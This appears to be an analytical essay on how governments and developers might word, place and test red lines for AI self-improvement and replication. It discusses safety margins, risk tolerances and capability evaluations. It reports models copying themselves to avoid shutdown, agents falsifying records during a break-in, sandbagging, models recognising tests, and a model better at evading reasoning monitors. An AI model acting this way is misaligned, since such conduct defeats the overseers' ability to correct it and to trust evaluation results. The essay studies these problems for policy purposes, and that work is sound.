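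A different provision may give the bill its widest reach. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. Any chatbot that can bluff in a card game has some capacity to deceive, and the agents that falsified records in the Hugging Face incident are a more serious example. A coding agent that can edit its own settings can arguably modify its functions.

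Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The press release supports this objection, since Sanders and Casar write in it that models can already get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. However, Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* points out that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot, because its restrictions partly depend on technical requirements that only advanced systems meet. That would protect small and old models but do little for the leading ones, which are the most likely both to meet the requirements and to have the traits.

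Sanders and Casar could answer that they want to restrict some current systems, since the bill would also pause advanced development. But then they should defend that position openly, because most people who hear "superintelligence" will imagine a machine that doesn't exist yet. A company whose existing product turned out to be illegal would have good reason to complain that nobody had warned it.

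The word "superintelligence" has also become less reliable. According to Common Dreams, President Trump told the UN General Assembly the day before the bill's release that US government documents would from then on call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. By that usage, a ban on superintelligence would ban all AI. Any agreement between states will have to define what it forbids without relying on the word.

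### Why people cross a badly drawn line in small steps

Military strategists have thought about the wording of limits for much longer. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who cannot communicate can still coordinate if one option, which he called a focal point, stands out to all of them. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York with no prior arrangement, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

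In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling applied the idea to limits in war, using the example of poison gas. "No gas" is a rule that two enemies can recognise without negotiating. If they tried to allow some gas, they would have to settle how much, where and against whom, and neither could be sure that the other understood the answer the same way. This advantage of a line at zero does not depend on how harmful the first small violation would be.

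*Arms and Influence* also explains how people wear down a limit. Schelling imagines a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in. When nobody objects, he stands up, then begins to wade. Each step is too small to be worth arguing over, and before long the parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

A company could lose control of its own research in the same way. At first, engineers approve every change an AI system proposes for its successor. Then they approve the changes in batches, and later they read only a summary that another AI system wrote. Finally, they approve a general plan once a quarter. The company could say at every stage that people approve the work, and no single stage would look like a reason to stop.

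The political scientist Dan Altman studies how states gain ground by getting around their rivals' red lines instead of openly defying them. The AI proposals have all four of the faults that he identifies in *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) as making this easier: a line can be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

A line is arbitrary if only the rule itself sets it apart from the points on either side. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up is arbitrary because a developer at 4.9 times its former pace is in practically the same position as one at 5.1. A manager who wants to continue can fairly ask why the company should stop there. Imprecise wording, such as "several months" or "a broad range", leaves people unsure where the line is. The superintelligence ban would be incomplete without a second test for narrow but catastrophic systems. Outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's measure when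 it depends on a competitor's secret training run.

Arbitrariness is probably the easiest of these problems to manage, because an arbitrary number can stand out once people use it. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is no less arbitrary than one of 52, but drivers know which number is on the sign. Schelling stressed that precedent can create a focal point. If every large developer adopted the same speed-up as its limit, a company that passed it would find that much harder to justify. Having thresholds of both two and five makes this easier, since a company that crosses the lower one can cite the higher one as evidence that there is no need to worry.

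President Obama gave up a clear line in his warning to Syria. In August 2012 he told reporters that the United States would reconsider its position on the civil war if it saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". The world already had a rule of the "no gas" kind, but Obama's phrase made the limit depend on how much was moved or used.

The following April, the White House told Congress that US intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. The White House wanted more evidence before acting. In June it confirmed several small attacks, estimated that they had killed 100 to 150 people, and promised more help to the opposition. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit suburbs of Damascus and, by the US government's estimate, killed more than 1,400 people.

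The imprecise wording made the early attacks easier to tolerate, because a few small attacks were not obviously "a whole bunch". Poor verification added months of delay. The response was also incomplete. Under a deal that Russia helped arrange, Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals but could keep chlorine, which has many ordinary uses. Using chlorine as a weapon was just as illegal, but international investigators later found that Syrian government forces had dropped it on towns in 2014 and 2015.

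Better wording might not have changed the outcome. Obama was reluctant to enter another war, and a leader who doesn't want to act can find a reason not to under almost any wording. But a warning against any use at all would have forced him to decide in April, when the attacks were small, instead of after the massacre in August.

For self-improvement, the closest thing to "no gas" would be a rule that no AI system may start or alter the training of another model unless a named person has approved that step in writing. An inspector could compare the training records with the signatures, and one unsigned change would be a violation however little it improved the model. The rule would miss improvements that need no training, such as better tools, and it would not stop people from signing changes they don't understand. Drafters could extend it to changes in tools and require the person who signs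 to explain any change to an inspector on request, without the system's help. Requiring explanations would slow research, and the effect would grow as research got faster, because a person can understand only so many changes in a week.

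## Placing the line early enough

A red line at the exact point where the danger begins comes too late, however well it is worded. Testing a model, interpreting the results and acting on them takes time, and developers keep improving their models in the meantime. Drafters therefore need to leave a safety margin between the line and the point where the danger begins.

### Working out the margin

Suppose a capability doubles every *D* months, and testing, decision and response together take *L* months. The capability doubles *L*/*D* times before the response takes effect, so the line can be no higher than

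danger ÷ 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>.

The line could be set by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for the evaluator METR, estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If it takes six months to respond, the time horizon will have grown by a factor of about 3.2 by then. If AI became dangerous at a time horizon of 100 hours, the line would have to be set at just under 32 hours.

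The 100-hour figure is an assumption, and nobody knows the real threshold. But Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. At the current pace they would pass 32 hours within a month, so anyone who believes the danger starts at 100 hours needs to set a line almost immediately.

The margin depends heavily on both *D* and *L*. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The table shows how many times lower than the danger level the line must be.

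| Doubling time | Basis | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 months | Trend since 2019 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 4.3 months | Trend since 2023 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 estimate | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.9 months | Trend since 2024 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 18 |

For a danger at 100 hours, these factors put the line anywhere from 72 hours down to less than 6.

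Governments can't easily change the doubling time, but they can shorten the delay by agreeing in advance who decides and what happens next. Cutting the delay from six months to three would raise the line from 32 hours to 56, so people could use more capable models without crossing it. The formula also assumes that developers work at full speed throughout the delay. If every developer had to stop training as soon as a model crossed the line, the margin would only have to cover the time it takes to notice the crossing, though developers not bound by the rule would continue training.

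Six months isn't especially pessimistic. In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached its trigger line for a doubling in the pace of progress, and it invited METR to check. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks on the review. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 60% in 11 weeks.

The review still didn't settle the question. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), reads the same review as showing that it already has. A government that wanted to decide for itself would have needed more time, because Anthropic redacted most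 of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) complained that the public version "is missing too much".

### Jumps, measurement errors and faster progress

Capability grows less smoothly than the formula assumes. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster's account of a prediction that went wrong within a month, gives an example from early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, whereas doubling every 3.6 months would have given a factor of 1.6. A model just below the line can therefore have a successor well above it. To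 allow for both a jump of this size and six months of growth, the line for a danger that arises at 100 hours would have to be at about 13 hours. This is a worst case, since part of a jump may be progress that would otherwise have come a little later.

Measurement errors can matter even more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 5.5 times the estimate. At that ratio, a cautious inspector who wanted the top of the range to stay below 32 hours would have to stop a model estimated at only 6 hours.

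Better tests make a large difference here. When METR increased its number of long tasks from 14 to 31, the top of the range for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. That improvement helps the cautious inspector as much as responding three months faster would.

Drafters must also measure the line and the danger on the same kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their time horizon on this work is a few hours at most, far below the 27 hours on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of forecasts based on such tests, puts the gap at a factor of 33 when models must succeed 80% of the time. A drafter who estimated the danger from real research but set the line with a benchmark could make an error ten times as large as the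 safety margin.

Using one scale throughout would solve the problem if the gap stayed constant, but according to the critique, it is widening. That would mean that capability on real work is doubling more slowly and needs a smaller margin. This is more reassuring about automated research than about hacking, because a break-in, like a benchmark task, has a clear result, which the attacker usually learns quickly.

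The doubling time could also shrink during the delay if AI speeds up AI research. If *D* fell steadily from 3.6 months to 1.8 over the six months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 5 instead of 3.2, and the line would have to move down to 20 hours. Cotra thinks a runaway acceleration is possible, but she also notes that each improvement takes more work as researchers use up the easy ones, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the present pace.

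### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

The calculation so far assumes the danger point is known. Koessler and colleagues would find it by working back from a tolerable level of risk, but the result is fragile, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a regulator will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophic attack on a power grid. Ten groups attempt one each year. Each group has to break into the network, reach the control system, and do damage that engineers can't quickly repair. If a group has a chance *p* of succeeding at each step, the yearly risk is about

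10 × *p*<sup>3</sup>.

Without AI, *p* is 1%, so the risk is 1 in 100,000. The regulator's limit allows *p* to rise to about 2.2%. The danger point would then be the test score at which a model helps attackers enough to raise *p* to that level, and the line would be set a safety margin below that score.

If a hundred groups made the attempt instead of ten, the risk would already be at the limit without any help from AI, and the regulator would have to forbid every model that helped attackers at all. Regulators could easily misjudge the number of attackers by a factor of ten, and that error is enough to turn a moderate threshold into a total ban.

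Other industries do set numerical limits. Koessler and colleagues note that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely must not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

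Some campaigners want existential risk from AI to meet at least the aviation standard of one catastrophe per billion flight hours, but they would have to decide what replaces the flight hour. If the standard applied to each hour for the world as a whole, it would permit a chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 114,000 per year. Applied to each hour that a copy of a model runs, it would permit almost nine catastrophes a year if a million copies ran around the clock. Even the stricter version might be too lax, because an existential catastrophe could kill everyone, while a plane crash kills hundreds of people.

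### Why AI risk estimates can't support such limits

Aviation engineers can't confirm a failure rate of one per billion flight hours by testing alone. To be 95% confident, they would need about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. So they estimate how often each component fails and calculate which combinations would bring the plane down. Jackson and colleagues trace the first large-scale use of this approach to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. The approach works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model that people use for almost anything.

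Jackson and colleagues' review, published in September 2026, draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The most basic problem it identifies is that analysts have no outcomes to check their models against. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that matter most have never happened, and waiting for one to test the models would defeat their purpose.

The estimates are also likely to be too low, because analysts can model only some of the ways a catastrophe might happen. Their total is closer to a lower bound, which is good enough for comparing safeguards, but a red line needs an upper bound on the risk.

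Most current risk models also treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI model good at one step is likely to be good at the others. In the power-grid example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI model raises *p* to 10% at every step, and a 90% chance that it makes no difference. The average value of *p* is then 1.9%, which seems to be within the limit. An analyst who multiplied the averages would estimate the yearly risk at about 1 in 15,000. The true risk is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, because almost all of it comes from the case in which the AI model helps with every step. These connections are hard to estimate because their number grows quickly. A risk model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45.

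Attackers and defenders also adapt, while most risk models describe a single moment. The data are poor too. Benchmarks can show that a capability exists, but they are much less informative about how often anyone would use it to do harm. And as more attackers use AI, it becomes harder to find out what they could have done without it.

Analysts fill these gaps with expert judgment, but few experts understand both AI and, say, power grids. Some analysts have therefore asked language models to play the experts. Jackson and colleagues call for careful validation of this method, since the estimates come from the same kind of system whose danger is being estimated. A more capable model might also have reasons to make itself look safe.

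Experiments could test individual steps. Researchers already run uplift studies, in which they give novices access to a model and measure how much it improves their performance. But these studies must be large when success is rare. Distinguishing a 1% success rate from 2.2% would take well over a thousand people in each group, to test just one of the three steps.

For now, a regulator can use a risk tolerance to make analysts state their assumptions and to find which matter most. There would be almost no evidence for a claim that a particular model meets a limit of one in a billion.

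### What a false alarm costs

Most of these uncertainties are reasons to lower the line, but a low enough line would forbid harmless models. The usual example is OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In February 2019 the company withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. If governments had shared the company's fear and banned anything more capable, they would have outlawed nearly every chatbot and coding assistant that people use today.

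OpenAI's caution was reasonable given what it knew, and it did little harm because it delayed one model by nine months. A permanent ban based on the same evidence would have been a serious mistake. Some researchers told Field and colleagues that early red lines could handicap beneficial work. They are right to worry about bans, but their objection is much weaker against a short delay.

The doubling time gives a rough way to compare the two kinds of error. A line set *k* times too low stops developers

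*D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*k*)

months too early. With *D* at 3.6, a line ten times too low stops them about a year too early, and a line ten times too high takes effect about a year too late. The errors are the same size, but governments can raise a line that turns out to be too low. They can't recall a dangerous model after someone has copied it.

An existential catastrophe would be irreversible, which is a good reason to err toward setting a red line too low, but it can't be the only consideration. If avoiding such a catastrophe outweighed everything else, it would have justified banning GPT-2.

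False alarms can also make people less safe, so even someone who cares only about human survival has a reason not to ban harmless models. Suppose a needless ban lowers the chance that governments will enforce the next one from 80% to 60%. If the next danger is real and only a ban can stop it, the false alarm has added 20 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured this effect for AI.

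A low line is easier to defend if governments can raise it quickly. The workshop participants generally wanted analysts to update risk models not only on fixed dates but also when the evidence changed substantially, for instance after a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable model. The same rule would suit a red line. Governments would have to review it whenever new tests showed that models just above it were harmless or that models just below it were harmful.

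### Yellow lines

Governments can also get an early warning without an early ban. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a "yellow line", a trigger line that models would reach before the red one. Developers would need to do only basic testing on models below the yellow line, but would have to meet stricter safety requirements for models above it.

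Suppose again that the danger begins at 100 hours, the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the full response takes six months. If preparing tests and deciding what to do takes four of those months, that work can start at a yellow line set just under 32 hours. The remaining two months require a margin of only a factor of about 1.5, so the red line can be set at 68 hours. Developers may then build models with twice the time horizon that a single red line would have allowed. If the yellow line is a false alarm, the result is four months of extra testing and planning.

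Yang and colleagues base their lines on both capability and safety. They imagine a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, and want both to improve at the same rate, along a line at 45 degrees. The red zone is where capability has run far ahead of safety. An advantage of this approach is that better safeguards could make a more capable model acceptable. But capability and safety have no common unit, so rescaling either axis changes which models fall in the red zone. A regulator would still have to choose specific tests and scores.

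The scheme fails if people note the warning and carry on as before. OpenAI's staff did this with the security alert that came two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A yellow line therefore has to require specific people to finish specific work by a deadline.

Even then, models may reach the red line early. If the time horizon doubled every 2.9 months instead of every 3.6, it would grow from 32 hours to 68 in a little over three months, and the preparations would be about three weeks late. Drafters could provide for this by making the red line apply early if the preparations are behind schedule, so that nobody may train a more capable model until the preparations are complete.

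## Testing whether a model has crossed the line

Developers and outside evaluators use much of the time a safety margin provides to run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. A good evaluation can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can rarely show that a model lacks one. Many of the arguments in 2025 and 2026 over whether AI had crossed a line stem from this difference.

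### From a threat to a verdict

Evaluators begin with a threat specific enough to test, such as an AI system that copies itself onto computers its owner doesn't control. They can't let a model attempt this on the real internet, so they design a proxy task. They might build a sealed network and ask the model to get past a password and move a large dummy file onto another machine. The file stands in for the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

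The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff do this. They connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its work from step to step. They try out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to ability. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Programs and people look for runs in which the model may have cheated, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. The staff also check that the model didn't just run out of its allowance of text. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

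To turn the results into a time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks and times them. It then fits a curve, which can be written as

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half.

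That average covers wide variation between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An inspector worried about one particular two-hour task can't rely on the time horizon and has to test the model on that task.

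Somebody must decide what score counts as crossing the line, preferably before the test, when nobody knows which choice would let the developer release the model. When the result is close to the limit, or different tests give conflicting results, developers rely on the judgement of experts and their own staff.

### Why failing a test proves little

If a model gets the dummy file out once, and reviewers are sure it didn't cheat, it can do the task. A failure has many possible explanations. The model may have lacked a tool that an attacker would supply, or run out of time. The task may have been broken, like many of those OpenAI was using before the Hugging Face break-in.

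Bad luck could also explain a model's failures. A model that succeeds 39% of the time will fail six times in a row in about one case in 20, so six consecutive failures only show, at 95% confidence, that the true success rate is no higher than about 39%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures. Even at a 1% success rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer can already run more than 100 agents at the same time, as OpenAI had about 1,200 exchanging messages in July.

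All this assumes that the attacker uses the evaluator's scaffold, but a better one may appear a month after release. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic concedes in its share prospectus that its models sometimes develop unexpected abilities in training, and that these may go unnoticed until after release.

Passing a test can also be misleading. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, people who maintain software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests of a popular coding benchmark. A pass shows that the model can do the proxy task, but whether it could do the real task depends on how much of that task the evaluators left out.

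### The disputed crossing on self-replication

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed one of the Beijing lines, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They tested two openly available models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They gave each model a scaffold with access to the computer it was running on and told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The Llama system succeeded in half of its trials and the Qwen system in 90%. Some systems could also copy themselves to avoid being shut down, or make copies that made more copies.

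The Fudan group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), extended the experiment to 32 systems, of which 11 succeeded. One of the successful models had only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. The researchers also described cases in which a system copied itself without explicit instructions.

A month later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published RepliBench and reached nearly the opposite verdict. Its researchers divided replication into four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, taking the model's weights from the developer, installing them on new machines, and keeping the copy running for a long time. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the groups, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had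 a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that number fell to nine. The measure is generous, because a success rate of only 7% per attempt is enough to meet it, but this is sensible, since an escaping model might be able to try again.

The models could rent cloud computers and steal model weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass cloud providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication yet, but were improving quickly.

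| | Fudan experiments | RepliBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the model starts with | Its own files, within reach and unguarded | Different conditions in each task, some with security to defeat |
| What it has to do | One complete task, ending in a working copy | Separate tasks, from raising money to keeping a copy alive |
| Main result | 11 of 32 systems succeeded | The best model did better than even in 15 of 20 groups |
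| Verdict | AI has crossed the line | No credible threat yet |

The Fudan researchers say the results disagree because earlier evaluators tested parts of the process, while their own test ran from end to end. Those evaluators had reported that models lacked the creativity, planning and persistence for some of the parts. The criticism is fair, because a model that fails an artificial subtask might find a way around it in a complete task. But the Fudan test could cover the whole task only because the task was short. The model did not have to pay for a server, fool an identity check or hide from an administrator. If a model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each of RepliBench's four abilities, and the chances were independent, it would succeed at all four about one time in 16.

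The Beijing line's exception for human approval and assistance doesn't settle whether a model crossed the line either. In the main experiments, the researchers ordered the copying, which looks like approval, and supplied the tools and files, which looks like assistance. The cases where a model copied itself without instructions are closer to crossing the line, although the model still had that assistance.

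The Fudan results are weak evidence that loss of control is approaching. Anyone can download Llama or Qwen and make a thousand copies, so one more copy on a laboratory computer changes very little. The dangerous case is a copy that its owner can't find or switch off, and RepliBench comes much closer to testing for that. To match the danger, a red line on replication should be drawn at copies that survive outside their owner's control.

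RepliBench's reassuring 2025 results are too old to rule out replication by the models of late 2026. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute put the success rate of leading models on its replication tests at about 60%, up from about 5% in 2023, though it still thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 also got past a company's security, which is one of the hardest parts of replication, although the break-in did not test replication itself.

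### Running out of hard tests for AI research

Evaluators can confirm that a model has replicated itself by checking whether the copy is running. No single result shows that a model can automate AI research, so they have to infer that ability from many smaller results. The best-known of these is METR's time horizon, but models have been getting too capable for its tasks to measure well.

When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the newest models already failed relatively few of them. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. In May it warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Evaluators call a test saturated when a model passes almost everything on it. The model's score then depends on a handful of the hardest tasks, which is why the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide.

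Choices in the analysis then matter more as well. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, 20% is about five weeks of progress. If a developer is close to a limit, a statistical correction like this could change whether it is over the limit, even though its model is the same.

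For their November report, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, which let them measure time horizons of up to 27 hours. They found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and on making programs run faster. But longer tasks only postpone the problem, because at the current pace the best models will reach a time horizon of 100 hours in about seven months. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks of that length would take 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person.

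The new tasks also test judgement, where models did much worse. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, welcomed these more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the failures. Developers can train a model to code by automatically rewarding it when its program works, but they have no similar automatic way to reward a promising research direction.

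This is the best evidence that AI can't yet run a research programme by itself. It is less useful for a red line on acceleration, because AI could greatly speed up research that people still direct. To measure that speedup, evaluators have to study people and AI working together.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot test of how much AI speeds up a research task. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script, a program that trains a finished model further, run as fast as possible. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this estimate more trustworthy than asking people how much faster they feel. But it compares one model with another, not with working without AI, and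 the single task has a clear score, which makes the models look more useful than they would on research without one.

OpenAI's internal data are broader, and the results vary by task. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, and their success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, 35% of the work of launching them, and 25% of the work of writing the code that runs finished models. Any single figure for how much of AI research a model can do therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a developer that wanted a low figure could choose more of the tasks its agents do badly.

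### What OpenAI and Anthropic concluded about their own models

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, one level below "Critical". Astra was the first model with that rating that OpenAI released to the public. GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, did not reach "High". OpenAI's 2025 policy had defined "High" as roughly the effect of giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Agents that fail more than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks can still meet that description, because an assistant doesn't have to work alone. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had crossed the line "rather than dodging".

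Anthropic's line is two years of progress in one year, and testing for it gave a much less definite answer. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's review of the company, published on 5 November. The evidence included about 15 interviews, internal surveys and data on training methods. The central measurement was an index combining the scores of Anthropic's models on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

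The estimate is just below two and the range extends well to either side, so the measurement alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the line. The answer also depends on what caused the speed-up. Rodriguez reports that METR was confident that more training compute wasn't responsible, and that its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years of progress, and would by itself have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Arguably, Anthropic has practically reached the line if the total pace counts, but has some way to go if only AI's contribution does. The index also measures test scores, whereas the policy published in 2025 used effective compute, and nobody knows exactly how to convert one into the other.

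Surveys of staff don't help much. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with another model. A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with the company's twofold gain if experiments have to wait for computing power, or if people ask AI to do things they would otherwise have skipped. People may also be bad at judging their own productivity.

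Outsiders couldn't have found the speed-up by testing Anthropic's public models. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at those could still argue that the pace of progress hadn't generally changed. The new evidence came from three internal models stronger than anything on sale, which METR saw only because Anthropic let it. Some critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR also acknowledged its own uncertainty, reporting that its understanding of what might slow progress changed several times as it received more detail.

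Anthropic told investors in its October share prospectus that much of its evidence on acceleration came from "lagging indicators" and that it had limited ability to measure the effect of its newest models, as Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’* reports. A rate of progress can be measured only after several models have come out. METR dated the change of pace to October 2025 and published its estimate 13 months later. When Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, it couldn't rule out that it had already met it.

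### Models that recognise a test

Every result so far rests on the assumption that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, and that assumption is getting weaker. In a November 2026 study, three METR researchers used AI agents to examine 19 alignment evaluations, which test whether a model misbehaves, and 36 capability evaluations. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

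A model that recognises an alignment test can behave well just for the test. In a capability test, the worry is that it will deliberately do badly, which evaluators call sandbagging. Either would defeat the Beijing red line on deception, but a model that recognises a test won't necessarily exploit it.

Evaluators look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by reading the model's written reasoning. When METR examined GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used an AI system to review this reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging. The review also caught many cases of cheating. METR also asked OpenAI to answer a checklist of questions, to make sure that nothing in how the company had built the model made the results misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) warns that the approach will need considerable work as models improve.

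Later results support the warning. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model can hide its intentions from such a monitor, a clean record of its reasoning is weaker evidence that it was trying to do well on the test. Astra's alignment scores were about the same as its predecessor's on most tests. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes the unchanged scores to mean that developers are losing ground. The scores could also mean that nothing has changed, and the tests don't show which explanation is right. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls models' possible awareness of tests "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety.

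### When nobody can rule out a crossing

When models pass most of the existing tests, developers often turn to evidence that is easier to dispute. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff for its decision on Claude Opus 4.6, because the model had passed most of the automated tests for AI research. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on the model's tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

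Anthropic went back to the five people whose answers suggested that the model had crossed the threshold. It found that they had misunderstood the threshold or, on reflection, were more pessimistic about the model, and it reported the final count as none out of 16. Even if each correction was right, rechecking only those five answers could lower the count but not raise it, and some of the other 11 people may have misunderstood the question too. Anthropic also used the model to debug the software used to test it.

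METR (2026) reviewed the risk report Anthropic published that month and judged that it didn't adequately support the company's conclusion on automated research. METR considered the staff survey weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. More fundamentally, it objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

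A stricter rule would treat a red line as crossed whenever nobody can rule out that it has been. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. The main argument for the rule is that it gives developers a reason to test well. When an unclear result lets a developer continue, the developer is better off with a weak test than a strong one, because a weak test seldom finds anything. Under the stricter rule, it would have to pay for better tests to sell its product. The rule also puts the burden of proof on the people who know most about the model.

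Whether the rule is worth its cost depends on what a crossing sets off. Suppose that after an unclear test there is a probability *q* that the model has really crossed. Treating a safe model as dangerous costs *C*, and treating a dangerous one as safe costs *H*. Acting as if the model has crossed is better on average when

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

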